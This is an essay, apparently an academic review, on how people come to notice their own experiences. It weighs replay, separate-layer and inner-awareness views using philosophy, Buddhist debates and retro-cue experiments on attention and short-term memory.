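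Minsky did not think that records were enough. In *Reflective Thinking*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, a woman called Joan reconsiders a hasty decision she made as a car approached. To do this, she needs descriptions of what she was thinking at the time. Minsky adds a "cognitive layer" to produce them, with parts that describe what lower-level parts have recently done. This layer can use some of the same processes that people use to think about events in the outside world. To think that she was reckless, Joan also needs a model of herself.

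One of the most compact statements of the replay view came from someone who also believed in layers. He proposed a trigger for reflection, which Rosenthal's theory lacks. People start to reflect when their usual ways of doing things fail, as when Joan's injured knee makes her think about how she walks. This fits a reader who notices a daydream because the page has stopped making sense, but it does not obviously fit one who notices it for no apparent reason.

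### The mechanism in steps

These ideas combine into a simple mechanism. Take the reader whose mind has wandered to a beach:

1. The reader imagines the beach, and the experience leaves a trace in short-term memory.
2. Something turns the reader's attention to the trace. For example, they reach the foot of the page and can't say what was on it.
3. The trace returns to the focus of short-term memory, so the reader can think about the beach again.
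4. The reader classifies what they find there as a daydream, and can now report that their mind was wandering.

The first three steps use only attention and memory, which people need for many other purposes. Experiments can test whether memory traces last long enough and whether people can return to them quickly enough. The fourth step is harder to explain because it turns a thought about a beach into a thought about having daydreamed.

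The writer Kaj Sotala isolates this step with the example of a robot that has a single workspace, which broadcasts one item at a time to the rest of the system. The first item is that it is raining outside. The next four items don't mention that the robot was ever aware of the rain. If no part of the system has saved that fact, the robot has lost it. But if some part has kept a record, the sixth item can be a report that at time 1 there was the thought that it was raining.

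If the robot had repeated its first thought at the sixth step, it would only have been thinking about the weather again. In its sixth thought, the robot also includes a time and classifies the rain as something it had thought. In Sotala's account, these additions come from a dedicated subagent that summarizes earlier mental activity.

Under a strict version of the replay view, no mechanism exists specifically for reflection, so there can be no such subagent. In other respects the robot is a good model of replay. Nothing represents its thought about the rain while that thought is occurring, and the later summary takes its turn in the same workspace as everything else.

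### Explaining noticing and explaining experience

Mill, Ryle and Sotala want to explain only how people come to know about their experiences, and they assume that people have experiences whether or not they look back at them. Minsky goes further and says that consciousness itself is a matter of how people think about records of their recent thoughts.

James took a middle position. He wrote that people's "effective consciousness" of their states is an after-consciousness. He quoted the physiologist Charles Richet, who said he would gladly accept any pain, however acute, that lasted a hundredth of a second and left no memory. But James thought that a completely unremembered state could still determine what someone does, so he did not make experience itself depend on memory.

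Other theories use short-term memory to explain all experience. The psychologist Nelson Cowan has been developing one since the 1980s, in which short-term memory is the active part of long-term memory and contains a small "focus of attention". In *Theories of Consciousness From the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View*, Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues propose that people are conscious of whatever is in this focus, which holds about three to five chunks. They locate its centre in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe towards the back of the brain. Information from sensory and frontal areas funnels into this hub, whereas in global workspace theory the important step is broadcasting information outwards.

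The theory clearly explains the first three steps. When the reader's attention moves to something else, the beach can drop out of the focus but stay active for a while, and attention can then bring it back. A chunk can also stand for much more than itself. Cowan and colleagues mention that someone can hold the words "Mary, Star, Mulberry" in mind and use them to retrieve three whole songs. Similarly, a reader might need only a brief label to recover a long daydream.

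But the theory does not explain how the reader notices the daydream. If the reader is conscious of the beach because it is in the focus, then bringing it back makes them conscious of the beach again. Something else has to make them conscious of having daydreamed.

Cowan and colleagues also discuss a finding that suggests a limit on replay. In experiments on "attribute amnesia," people judge on every trial whether a patch of colour matches a word they have just read. If the experimenter then unexpectedly asks what colour the patch was, they often cannot say. The colour may never have entered the focus of attention, because the judgment had become automatic, or it may have entered too briefly for people to memorise it. If it entered too briefly, people can have an experience and use it but be unable to replay it moments later.

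Rowlatt (2008), in *Consciousness and Memory*, suggests that consciousness may simply be what it is like to have certain kinds of short-term memory. She matches three kinds of consciousness to three parts of the memory system:

- Consciousness of what the senses deliver corresponds to sensory memory, which preserves sights and sounds for a fraction of a second.
- Consciousness of other information that people can use in reasoning corresponds to the stores of working memory.
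- Consciousness of one's own thinking corresponds to working memory's "central executive."

The last match matters most for noticing, but it is also the weakest. In Baddeley's model, which Rowlatt relies on, the executive directs attention and manipulates information but does not store it. Rowlatt's account of the executive explains how people carry on a train of thought, but they can do that without noticing that they are thinking.

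Rowlatt finds it hard to see how a creature with no memory at all could experience anything, so memory may be necessary for consciousness. But she acknowledges that having a sensory memory does not guarantee experience, because a creature could use one for unconscious learning. She therefore relies on the correspondence between kinds of consciousness and kinds of memory, and regards her proposal as an inference to the best explanation.

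Steven Byrnes, who also writes about the brain, asks where people get the concept of awareness, deliberately leaving experience aside. He starts from the idea that the cortex can do only about one thing at a time, so someone reading insurance documents cannot also ponder the meaning of life at that moment. The brain learns to predict its own workings, as it does everything else, so it builds a model of this limit. The model represents awareness as a kind of container that holds one thought at a time.

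On this account, thinking of an apple and thinking "this apple is on my mind" are two different thoughts, and a person has to stop thinking only of the apple to have the second. This gives the just-past claim some support that does not depend on Comte's views about organs. It supports the attention claim less, because in Byrnes's account each thought readily leads to the other by association, so a person might move between them without consulting a stored trace.

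### Replaying red gives red again

The main objection to the replay view is that returning an experience to short-term memory produces the wrong content. If a driver sees a red light and then replays the experience, the driver should experience red again rather than become aware of having seen it.

James made a similar objection to the psychologists of his day, many of whom assumed that a memory is just a revived image. He replied that a revived image is only a duplicate. A clock that strikes today also struck yesterday, but today's stroke is not a memory of yesterday's. Likewise, a feeling is not a memory of an earlier feeling merely because the two are alike. For an image to be a memory, the person must place it in the past, and specifically in *their own* past, by thinking that they directly experienced the event.

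Russell ran into a related difficulty. By his definition, being conscious of an image of a cat seems to require an image of that image, which would presumably also just look like a cat. He doubted that there are any images of images.

Adding a time to the trace is the obvious repair, but it isn't enough. It requires little change to the replay view, since James thought that the just-past already comes with a feeling of pastness. But if the trace of red comes back marked as two seconds old, the driver can conclude that the light was red two seconds ago, which is a fact about the light rather than about the driver's experience of it.

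Recording where the information came from looks more promising. Sotala compares a robot that only registers that it is raining with one whose workspace also records that the information came from sensor 62. In the second robot, another part of the system can estimate how reliable that sensor is. Similarly, a driver's trace of red might be marked as seen rather than imagined, which would let the driver think "I saw red."

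A mark that means "this came through my eyes" is already information about the driver's own mind, at least in a minimal sense. A defender of replay could say that the mark means nothing by itself. Perhaps traces of things seen are more detailed than traces of things imagined, and people infer the source from the detail. But concluding "I saw this" is itself a thought about seeing, and the defender still has to explain where people get the idea of seeing.

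The natural answer is that they learn it. Ryle pointed out that what people recall always has the form "myself doing so and so," so a person recalls hearing the thunder and not just the thunder. He took this as a fact about recollection and did not explain it. Byrnes's explanation is that someone who has learned the concept of awareness can apply it to an apple or a clap of thunder. On this view, a person recalls seeing red by applying that concept to a memory trace of red.

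If people apply the concept only when they look back, nothing has to represent the experience while it is going on. Tomasik (2014) suggests that this may be the normal case, and that people may first ask whether they were conscious of something when they look back. Sotala makes a similar suggestion about an exercise in which the psychologist Susan Blackmore has her students ask themselves, "Was I conscious just now?" He thinks the question is hard at first because people have no clear idea what to look for in their earlier states, and that it becomes easier as they learn. In Rosenthal's theory, by contrast, every experience comes with a thought about it from the start.

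The driver still needs a reason to apply the concept. A memory trace of red might look the same whether the driver consciously saw the light or only registered it. One solution, which Tomasik's discussion suggests, is that only information the brain has broadcast widely stays in memory. A person could then treat anything they find in memory as something they experienced.

Under this rule, someone who counts the clock's strokes afterwards would conclude that they had been hearing them all along. That belief about their past experience would be false if the strokes had left a trace without being experienced, and became conscious only when attention reached the trace. Tomasik accepts that such mistakes are possible, because even a false memory of an event seems to include having been conscious of it.

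Minsky answers that parts of the brain can detect events in other parts. He sees nothing peculiar in this, because most parts of the brain have no direct connection to the outside world and respond only to other parts. But one part responding to another is too common to explain noticing. Later stages of the visual system respond to earlier ones, yet they still represent edges, shapes and colours in the world. *Momentary Mental State* therefore adds that some parts must *learn* to recognise certain brain events, such as the activity of the systems that manage memories. This reintroduces the learned concept and, if the detectors have no other function, something very like Armstrong's inner sense.

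Replay might work without any thought about experience in one situation, when an experimenter asks "What were you seeing just now?" The experimenter has already mentioned seeing, so the person can answer "red" by attending to the memory trace alone. Some apparent noticing in laboratories may work this way. This cannot explain how a reader notices a daydream when nobody has asked.

Every change that lets the replay view explain unprompted noticing therefore reintroduces a higher-order state. This refutes the view only if "no further layer" means that people never form such a state. A more modest version is still possible, in which people form one only occasionally, after the experience, and with the same attention, memory and concepts that they use for everything else. This version differs from the separate-layer view on mechanisms and timing.

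### A theory with both

In 2022 Hakwan Lau, Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming combined self-monitoring with memory in a theory. Their main question is why experiences feel the way they do. They suggest that what it is like to see scarlet depends on how similar that experience is to every other possible experience, such as seeing crimson, which is very similar, or blue, which is very different.

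To use these similarities, the brain needs some grasp of how its own sensory signals relate to one another. Lau and his co-authors think implicit memory provides this, just as it lets people use skills they can't describe. The reality monitor from Lau's earlier theory determines whether a signal leads to an experience. Explicit memory then adds categories, expectations and knowledge about oneself. Without those, they say, the taste of steamed grouper with soy sauce would be strange and unfamiliar.

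When people consciously recall an event, they seem to replay it by projecting its details back into the sensory system, even though the brain could save space by storing memories as compact summaries. Computer models of memory replay usually replay abstract summaries instead. According to the theory, detailed replay makes fine similarities available, which would help people to generalise from past events and recognise when something is new, but this is still a hypothesis.

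The theory supplies some of what a simple replay account lacks. Its monitor distinguishes imagery from perception, so it would mark a replayed red as not out there now. Explicit memory could supply the concept of seeing and the idea of oneself as the one who saw. Noticing might therefore take its content from replay but need a monitor to mark that content as a memory.

Lau and his co-authors do not present this as an account of noticing. In one of their own examples, lucid dreaming, people realise that they are dreaming, yet the dream may still seem real. The researchers take this to mean that the automatic monitor still classifies the dream as real while the dreamer explicitly judges that it isn't. If so, the monitor alone cannot explain explicit judgments about one's own experience.

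People with aphantasia, another of their examples, have no vivid mental imagery, yet according to one early report they do about as well as others on working-memory tasks such as mentally rotating an object. They may be using a different method. But if short-term memory can work without imagery, noticing an experience may need only a record of it, not a replay of how it felt. If noticing does need that replay, people with aphantasia should have unusual difficulty noticing what they have just seen.

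### What each view predicts

The table gives the most natural predictions of each view. Defenders of the inner-awareness view hold that every experience includes inner awareness, and the predictions listed for their view are about that awareness. They can accept either of the other accounts of explicit noticing.

| | Separate layer | Replay | Inner awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Noticing can start during the experience | Noticing comes after the part of the experience that it is about | None |
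| Memory load | Little effect | People notice less, and in less detail | No effect |
| Errors | People can misjudge an experience while their memory of it is fresh | Errors resemble memory errors and increase with time | Errors arise only in later judgments |
| Patients | Some could lose noticing but keep attention and short-term memory | Losing short-term memory should impair noticing | Nobody has experiences without it |
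| Brain regions | Noticing uses something beyond the regions for attention and memory | Noticing uses the regions for attending to any recent memory | The regions for the experience itself |

Few of these predictions clearly distinguish replay from a separate layer. A short delay fits both accounts. Long experiences would also make them hard to tell apart, because someone who notices a toothache that has lasted all morning could be attending to the pain of a second ago or to the pain they have now.

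Memory load could also impair noticing if some separate-layer theories are right. LeDoux's version depends on working memory, and any monitor may need working memory to hold its results until the person can report them. If people noticed their experiences just as well when a demanding task had filled their short-term memory, that result would be more informative, because it would count strongly against the replay view.

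Some errors would also fit both theories. Byrnes describes hearing the word "smile," which takes about 0.4 seconds to say. At first the brain has not yet identified the word, but people asked immediately afterwards remember hearing "smile" from the beginning. A replay theorist can say the brain has revised the record, while a higher-order theorist can say a higher-order state has misrepresented what happened. A better test would look for people who can describe in detail what they have just been shown but sincerely deny having experienced it. Replay would have trouble explaining such people unless they had misclassified the trace.

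Replay could also explain evidence from patients and brain regions that seems to support a separate layer. A patient who kept attention and short-term memory but no longer noticed their own experiences might have lost the concepts needed for the fourth step of replay, rather than a separate layer. Likewise, a region that is active when people think "I was daydreaming," but not when they recall a coloured circle, might be a dedicated monitor or might store general knowledge about oneself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare noticing one's own experience with other tasks that use the same concepts, such as judging what someone else has just experienced.

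## Is experience already aware of itself before anyone reflects?

The replay view does not easily explain how a memory of red becomes the thought "I saw red." The step is easier to explain if, as the inner-awareness view holds, seeing red already includes some awareness of seeing. Someone recalling the experience would then remember the seeing as well as the red.

Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist, gave the view its best-known modern form in 1874. He argued that someone who hears a tone is mainly aware of the tone, the primary object, and incidentally aware of hearing it, the secondary object. In his view, both kinds of awareness belong to a single mental act.

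Brentano called the incidental awareness "inner perception" and distinguished it from "inner observation," in which people turn their full attention on a mental event. In *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2013), Bitbol and Petitmengin explain that he thought inner observation would make the event disappear. Inner perception only requires attention broad enough to take in more than its main object. Bitbol and Petitmengin compare it to noticing that a telescope is vibrating while watching a planet. Brentano therefore held that experience is aware of itself, but he agreed with Mill that people have to study a mental event afterwards, in memory, if they want to examine it closely.

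### Hearing a melody

Edmund Husserl, Brentano's student and the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live through it), tied inner awareness to the experience of time. In *Self-No-Self?* (2010), Thompson explains Husserl's account with a melody. At each moment, a listener has an impression of the note that is sounding, a "retention" of the notes just gone, and an anticipation of the notes to come. Retention differs from recall because the note just gone is still part of the melody the listener is hearing, whereas recalling yesterday's concert brings back something absent.

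Retention sounds much like what James called primary memory. But Husserl thought people retain both the note and their hearing of it. In Thompson's version of the argument, a listener can be aware of notes slipping into the past only by being aware of having just heard them. If so, any experience of something that lasts must include some awareness of itself.

This is not obvious. A listener might simply hear a note as past, much as someone who isn't thinking about their eyesight sees a distant hill as far away. Like the driver's time-stamped memory of red, this would not require any awareness of the experience itself.

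Retention also differs from replay because it happens automatically whenever someone hears a melody, while replay requires attention to return to a stored trace. The two could work together, though. If people retain their own hearing for a moment, they can turn their attention to it even after the note has stopped.

### What is left for reflection to add

Dan Zahavi, a contemporary philosopher who builds on Husserl, calls the awareness that comes with every experience "pre-reflective self-awareness." He argues that this awareness does not take the experience as its object. Thompson illustrates the point with a comparison from Dorothée Legrand: it makes sense to ask what a singer is singing, but not what someone who jumps is jumping. Likewise, seeing has an object, such as the sky, but the awareness that comes with seeing has none. For Zahavi, reflection makes the experience an object that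 the person attends to and can describe.

Jean-Paul Sartre thought reflection also adds the "I." In an example Thompson quotes, a man runs after a streetcar. He is conscious of the streetcar he has to catch and, in the background, of being conscious of it, but he isn't conscious of himself as the one running. The "I" appears when he thinks about the chase later, and then it seems to have been there all along.

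Uriah Kriegel's theory is closer to Rosenthal's, because it explains inner awareness as a kind of representation. But it needs only one state, since a conscious perception of the sky represents both the sky and itself. Giustina, in *Nature Does Not Yet Say No to Inner Awareness*, points out that this avoids an infinite regress without adopting Rosenthal's view that the awareness is unconscious. Kriegel holds that people are usually aware of their experiences only peripherally, and that reflection moves this awareness to the centre of attention.

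All of these accounts imply that a reader who daydreams about a beach is aware of daydreaming from the start. That sounds wrong, since the reader discovers it only half a page later. Defenders can answer that the reader was aware of the daydreaming but had not attended to it or classified it. But then the view is hard to test, because the reader would report nothing before noticing the daydream, whether or not the inner awareness existed.

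### The Buddhist dispute

Buddhist philosophers were arguing about whether experience is aware of itself at least two thousand years ago. Mascarello (2025), in *Self-Awareness in Tibetan Buddhism*, follows the historian Zhihua Yao in tracing the argument to a question about the Buddha's omniscience. If the Buddha knows everything in a single instant, he must also know his own knowing in that instant. An early school, the Mahāsāṃghikas, accepted this and said that a mind knows itself while it knows other things, just as a lamp lights both the room and itself.

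The rival Sarvāstivāda school held that a moment of mind can know only an earlier moment. Its members answered the lamp comparison by saying that a fingertip cannot touch itself and a knife cannot cut itself. The Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva later said the same of a sword, in a verse that the Tsadra Foundation reproduces online. Neither set of comparisons proves much, and some Sarvāstivādins admitted that theirs were secondary to an argument about causes.

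Hu's *Self-Cognition?* (2018) sets out that argument as Saṃghabhadra gave it in the fifth century. Fire causes smoke only if there would be no smoke without the fire. It makes no sense to ask whether a moment of awareness would have occurred without itself, so no moment of awareness can be its own cause. Saṃghabhadra thought that knowing something is a causal process, so he concluded that no moment of awareness can know itself.

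The argument's weak point is its assumption that all awareness is causal. Śāntarakṣita, an eighth-century defender of self-awareness, denied that awareness acts on itself as a knife acts on bread. According to Thompson, he thought awareness has no division into agent, action and object. The argument also applies only to something without parts. Hu notes that a hand can touch the body it belongs to, because one part of the body touches another. If an experience is a complicated brain state, one part of it could represent the rest. But then it is hard to say whether that part belongs to the experience or is a separate layer.

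Saṃghabhadra's own account of noticing closely resembles the replay view. Someone first sees blue, perhaps with a feeling of pleasure. The noticing comes in the next moment, when their "mental consciousness" takes up what has just happened and they may think "it is blue" or "I've perceived some object." The same faculty produces thoughts about colours and thoughts about perceptions, so it doesn't exist specially for reflection.

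One difference is that Saṃghabhadra's school held that past moments still exist, so he did not need a memory store to preserve them. Another is that Hu compares the second moment to Armstrong's inner sense, which is a separate layer. The Sarvāstivādins clearly supported the just-past claim, but their model doesn't settle whether the second moment needs a special mechanism.

The Mahāsāṃghikas are also hard to classify, partly because much of what historians know about them comes from their opponents. Levman (2025), in *Self reflexivity in early Buddhism*, explains the lamp as two minds working at once, one directed outward and one inward. On this reading, the lamp illustrates a separate layer that works at the same time as the experience, rather than one experience that is aware of itself.

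### The argument from memory

Dignāga, a Buddhist philosopher who lived from about 480 to 540, gave the most influential argument for inner awareness. Ganeri (1999), in *Self-Intimation, Memory and Personal Identity*, reconstructs it from a few terse verses and Dignāga's own commentary on them. Applied to someone who saw a blue sky yesterday, it runs as follows:

1. The person can now remember seeing the sky, and not only the sky.
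2. People can remember only what they experienced at the time.
3. So yesterday the person experienced the seeing as well as the sky.
4. If a separate experience made them aware of the seeing, they could remember that experience too. By premise 2 it would need a further experience, and so on without end.
5. There is no such endless series, because people's minds do move on from one thing to the next.
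6. So the seeing was aware of itself.

The first premise depends on a difference between remembering an event and remembering experiencing it. Ganeri says he might remember the rallies in a Wimbledon final but not where he was or how he came to see them. Giustina limits the second premise to episodic memory, in which people recall events in their own lives as they lived through them, because people can also remember that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 without having been there. She points out that the police ask people about an accident only if they witnessed it.

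Ganeri finds two gaps in the argument. First, steps 4 and 5 show only that the series must stop somewhere, not that it stops at the first experience. He describes a walker whose legs begin to ache during an absorbing conversation and who notices the ache only when the conversation lapses. Perhaps only the noticing, not the pain, was aware of itself. The unconscious thoughts that Rosenthal proposes would also stop the series, because they would leave nothing to remember.

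The second gap is more useful to the replay view. People must have experienced a plane crash to remember it, because something has to connect the crash to their memory. But their experience of the crash is already in their mind, so it could affect memory directly, without a further experience of it.

Ganeri suggests Dignāga could reply that carrying information is different from being what the information is about. A camera that photographs a crash does not thereby photograph itself. On this view, a person can remember an experience only if the experience was itself experienced. A defender of replay can accept the distinction and still say that the person thinks about the experience only when they look back.

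Śāntideva, who lived about two centuries after Dignāga, made a similar proposal. In a translation on the Tsadra Foundation's website, he writes that "memory comes from connection with another experience, as with the shrew's poison." Thompson retells the philosopher Jay Garfield's version of the story, in which a rat bites a hibernating bear and the wound becomes infected. In spring the bear feels the pain and concludes that something bit it, although it was not aware of the bite at the time. In the same way, someone might remember only the blue sky and infer that they saw it.

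Thompson objects that remembering doesn't feel like inference. Reading the date stamp on a letter lets someone think about the day it was sent, but it doesn't give them an experience of that day. Following Husserl, he holds that people remember yesterday's sky by re-presenting their experience of seeing it, which is why the sky seems past. He offers this as the best explanation of what memory is like, not as a proof.

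Even if Thompson is right about what remembering feels like, the feeling may not show how the memory came about. In *Speak, Memory*, Silins doubts that the bear remembers the bite at all, but he defends Śāntideva's basic idea with modern psychology. People who have just studied a list containing "butter," "sandwich" and "rye" often seem to remember "bread," which was not on it. People also sometimes remember an event from a viewpoint they never had, such as seeing themselves watch fireworks. Many psychologists conclude that people construct memories from whatever information they have when they remember. If accurate memories form in this way too, someone could remember seeing the sky without having been aware of seeing it at the time.

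These findings remove much of the reason for believing premise 2, but they don't refute it, because a constructed memory might still depend on past awareness.

Silins also objects that the argument can't show that people are aware of every experience, since they forget most of them. Kriegel and Giustina answer that people could have remembered the forgotten experiences. Silins thinks this confuses what is possible with what actually happened. Everyone can be tickled, and people who are being tickled laugh, but it doesn't follow that everyone is laughing. Similarly, perhaps people were aware only of the experiences they later remembered.

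### Is there anything there to find?

Some philosophers see no reason to think people are aware of their own experience before they reflect on it, because even people who look for the experience itself find only the world. Gilbert Harman made this transparency argument in 1990, saying that someone who looks at a tree and tries to attend to features of their visual experience will end up attending to features of the tree.

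Taking off one's glasses seems to be a counterexample to transparency. The page looks blurred, but few people conclude that the ink has run, so they seem to be aware of something about their seeing. A defender of transparency can reply that the blur is still only a way for the page to look. The same reply applies to Giustina's example of remembering a concert. She says that people recall both the music and how it sounded to them, but how it sounded could just be how the music seemed to be. The elation she felt during her favourite song is harder to explain this way, because elation doesn't seem to be a feature of the song.

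Silins adds that deliberate searching may be the wrong way to look for an awareness that is supposed to exist without reflection. This protects the inner-awareness view, but the more elusive the awareness is, the less anyone can use introspection as evidence for it.

In *Is There a Persuasive Argument for an Inner Awareness Theory of Consciousness?*, Daniel Stoljar goes through the main arguments for the theory without relying on introspection and finds none of them persuasive. He thinks people can remember seeing the sky simply because they saw it and now represent it as having been blue. Giustina replies that nobody can perceive yesterday's sky today, and that if "represent" just means "remember," Stoljar has not explained the memory. The complaint is fair, but Śāntideva's inference could supply the missing detail.

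Stoljar also rejects an argument from attention. People can attend to any of their experiences, and they can attend only to what they are aware of, so it seems they must be aware of all their experiences. Stoljar replies that he can attend to whatever is in his pocket, even if he doesn't know what it is, because he could find out first. Giustina answers that experiences are different, since someone who has felt faintly melancholy for an hour while working can attend to the feeling just by shifting their attention, whereas someone who wants to attend to the Taj Mahal has to go there.

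Giustina is right that the shift is easy, but shifting attention could itself make the person aware of the melancholy. Attention has this role in Sauret and Lycan's theory, described earlier. A person may need to be aware of a feeling while consciously attending to it, but not beforehand.

Memories of being absorbed in something don't settle the matter either. Silins quotes the skateboarder Andrew Reynolds, who often had no idea what music had been playing during a contest and called the state a "blackout." But he also said, "you know what you're doing." His report would count against inner awareness only if he remembered that the awareness was missing, and it is doubtful that memory contains that kind of detail.

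### What this means for the other two views

If the inner-awareness view is right, it solves the replay view's main problem. A driver who remembered a red light could recover an awareness of seeing it that had been there from the start. They would need the concept of seeing only to describe what they found. This works only if memory keeps the awareness as well as the red, and Ganeri's tennis example suggests it doesn't always. Something would still have to turn the driver's attention to that awareness.

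A separate layer would then be unnecessary for ordinary experience, since the experience itself would provide the awareness that Rosenthal attributes to a second-level thought. Explicitly noticing the experience might still require a separate thought. An inner-awareness theorist can accept that or say that attention to the experience is enough.

If the view is wrong, neither attention nor memory can recover an awareness of seeing, because there was none. Either replay would have to create it by applying a learned concept to what the person remembers, or a further state would, perhaps while the experience was still going on. Stoljar's *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection* describes a "rationalist" theory that explains noticing without replay or a further state. On this theory, rational people can simply form the belief that they are in a conscious state when they are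 in it, much as they can avoid obvious contradictions.

The arguments from memory and attention do not establish that every experience is aware of itself, though they leave open that some are. A reader who says "I was daydreaming" may therefore be putting into words something they had been dimly aware of for half a page, or they may be discovering it for the first time.

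## Does recent experience last long enough, and can it be re-read fast enough?

Whether or not experience is aware of itself, the replay view requires an experience to leave a trace that outlasts it, and attention to reach that trace before it fades. For noticing to seem simultaneous with the experience, attention must also get there quickly. Psychologists have been measuring how long such traces last and how fast attention reaches them since the 1960s, though nearly always with letters, shapes and faint patterns rather than moods or daydreams.

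### How much is left after a second

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people arrays of up to twelve letters for a twentieth of a second. When they tried to report every letter, they managed about four, and they often insisted that they had seen more. Sperling then showed them three rows of four letters and asked for only one row. A high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared told people which row to report, and they could usually name about three of its four letters. They didn't know beforehand which row it would be, so about three letters must have been available from every row, or nine in all. The advantage over reporting the whole array shrank as the tone came later, and it was gone after about a second.

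Psychologists call this brief, detailed store iconic memory. Later experiments with retro-cues found a memory that lasts longer. In 2003 Rogier Landman and colleagues showed people eight rectangles, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again, one of which might have changed its orientation. People often miss such changes, but they did much better if a cue pointed to the relevant rectangle during the blank, even a second and a half after the first display disappeared.

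In a 2008 follow-up, Ilja Sligte and colleagues found that retro-cues gave people access to at least twice as many items as they could hold securely, and that this access lasted about four seconds. A new pattern in the same place erased the extra items, but a flash of light did not. The ordinary, secure part of short-term memory does survive new input. Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that it holds about four items.

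These limits fit the replay view better in some cases than in others. Someone who notices that they are enjoying a piece of music needs a trace that is at most a second or two old. A reader who has been daydreaming for half a page can have only the end of the daydream in short-term memory, and must retrieve the rest from long-term memory or infer it from remembering nothing of the page. Reading also brings new patterns to the eyes several times a second, which would quickly erase the extra items that Sligte found. These experiments didn't test memory for imagined things, so it is unclear whether the memory of an imagined beach is as fragile.

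### Seeing something after it has gone

Sperling's letters were easy to see, and the tone seemed to affect only which letters people remembered. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues tested if a late cue could also affect whether people see something at all. They showed a striped patch, so faint that people often missed it, inside one of two rings. Afterwards one of the rings dimmed for a moment, which drew attention to its side. The ring that dimmed was equally likely to be the one that had held the patch or the empty one, so the dimming didn't indicate where the patch had been.

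Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024) report in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* that people judged the tilt of a patch more accurately, and rated it as more visible, when the ring around it dimmed afterwards. This happened whether the ring dimmed 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds after the patch.

The cue might have made people see patches they would otherwise have missed. It might also have kept their memory sharp for patches they had already seen. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tried to separate these possibilities. Their 17 participants turned a second, clearly visible patch until its tilt matched the one they remembered. When people have seen a patch, their errors should cluster around zero, and when they are guessing, their errors should be spread evenly over all angles.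 So the distribution of errors should be a mixture:

P(error) = *g* × (flat distribution) + (1 − *g*) × (bell curve centred on zero)

Here *g* is the proportion of guesses, and the width of the bell curve shows how precise people are when they aren't guessing. A cue that helps people report patches they would otherwise have missed should lower *g*, while one that keeps memories precise should make the bell curve narrower.

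Without a cue, people guessed about 45% of the time. They guessed less often when the ring around the patch had dimmed than when the other ring had. The standardised effect was 1.23 at 100 milliseconds (0.8 counts as large) and 0.42 at 400 milliseconds. The width of the bell curve did not change detectably. Thibault and colleagues concluded that late attention had made people conscious of patches they would otherwise have missed.

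This rules out a memory that gradually blurs, but memories can also vanish all at once. If people saw a patch and then lost it completely, a cue that prevented the loss would reduce guessing without affecting precision. Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck reported such sudden losses in 2009, but over several seconds, and it would be surprising if people lost a single patch within half a second. Visibility ratings can't show whether this happened, because people give those from memory too.

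Szaszkó and colleagues raise other doubts. A ring has edges at every angle, so a bright ring might interfere with the trace of a tilted patch more than a dimmed ring does. People also perceive faint things late, perhaps by a tenth of a second, so participants may have perceived the patch and the cue closer together than they were shown. Participants also had to wait for a prompt before answering, so the experiment may have tested memory rather than perception. In a study by Xia and colleagues, the dimming helped even when people always knew where the patch would be, so it may not have worked by directing attention.

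When Szaszkó and colleagues removed the prompt, the effect nearly disappeared. In one experiment, 19 people judged easily visible patches, and in a second, 24 people looked for patches hidden in visual noise. Neither group was significantly more accurate when the cue was on the correct side. Response times differed by only a few milliseconds. Szaszkó and colleagues count this as evidence that late attention affects perception, but it is weak. Their test was also hard to pass, because participants could answer before the cue appeared.

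A sound can't interfere with the edges of a patch as a ring might. In *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets*, Rimsky-Robert, Störmer and colleagues (2019) played sounds from the left or right before or after a faint patch. When the sound came 150 milliseconds after the patch, people responded faster if it came from the patch's side than from the other side, probably by 9 to 37 milliseconds. Across all the delays, sounds from the patch's side also made people very slightly better at detecting it. At 450 milliseconds there was no clear benefit.

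The location of the sound seems to matter. *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility* (Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each with 35 people, that used a tone from no particular direction and a patch that was always in the centre. Tones before the patch made people more likely to see it. Tones after the patch made no difference in three of the experiments. In the fourth, where the patch was easier to see, a tone 200 milliseconds after it increased "seen" reports but did not clearly improve people's ability to tell patches from blanks. The researchers could not rule out that the tone had only made people more confident or more willing to say "seen."

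A late alert therefore does little unless it directs attention to something specific. This fits the replay view, in which attention has to select a particular memory trace.

### Recognising a word without seeing its letters

In all these experiments, some visual trace of the patch may have survived until the cue arrived. Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, tried to destroy the visual trace before directing attention to whatever remained. They showed French words for 12, 24, 36 or 48 milliseconds, with strings of symbols immediately before and after. These strings, called masks, disrupt the visual details of a word and often stop people from seeing it, but earlier research had found that the brain can still process the word's meaning.

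About a quarter of a second after the written word appeared, participants heard a related or unrelated spoken word. After "hedgehog," for example, they might hear "porcupine" or "automaton."

In the first experiment, 15 people named the written word aloud, guessing if they had to, then said whether it had been in upper or lower case and rated its visibility. After hearing a related word, they were better at naming words shown for longer than 12 milliseconds. They were also better at detecting that there had been a word, measured by comparing visibility ratings with those from trials without one. This improvement in detection was reliable at 36 and 48 milliseconds. But they were no better at reporting the case.

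In a second experiment, 18 people judged whether the word had been above or below the centre of the screen. In a third, also with 18 people, the question was about case again, and confidence ratings replaced the visibility ratings. Both had broadly the same result as the first, although the benefit for naming was weaker in the second.

The effects were small. Whether the spoken word was related accounted for about 4% of the variation in detection in the first experiment and 1% in the second, while the duration of the written word accounted for 73% and 48%. The benefit for naming increased with duration. The estimated odds ratios for this increase, where 1 would mean no increase, were 1.02 to 1.36 in the first experiment, 1.002 to 1.27 in the second and 1.16 to 1.50 in the third.

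People who heard "porcupine" may simply have guessed "hedgehog." To estimate how common such guesses were, the researchers looked at trials where the spoken and written words were unrelated, and counted how often people answered with a word related to the one they heard, such as "bee" after "hive." They then scored these guesses as correct, so that guessing raised the scores in both conditions. This works only if people guess from the spoken word about equally often in both.

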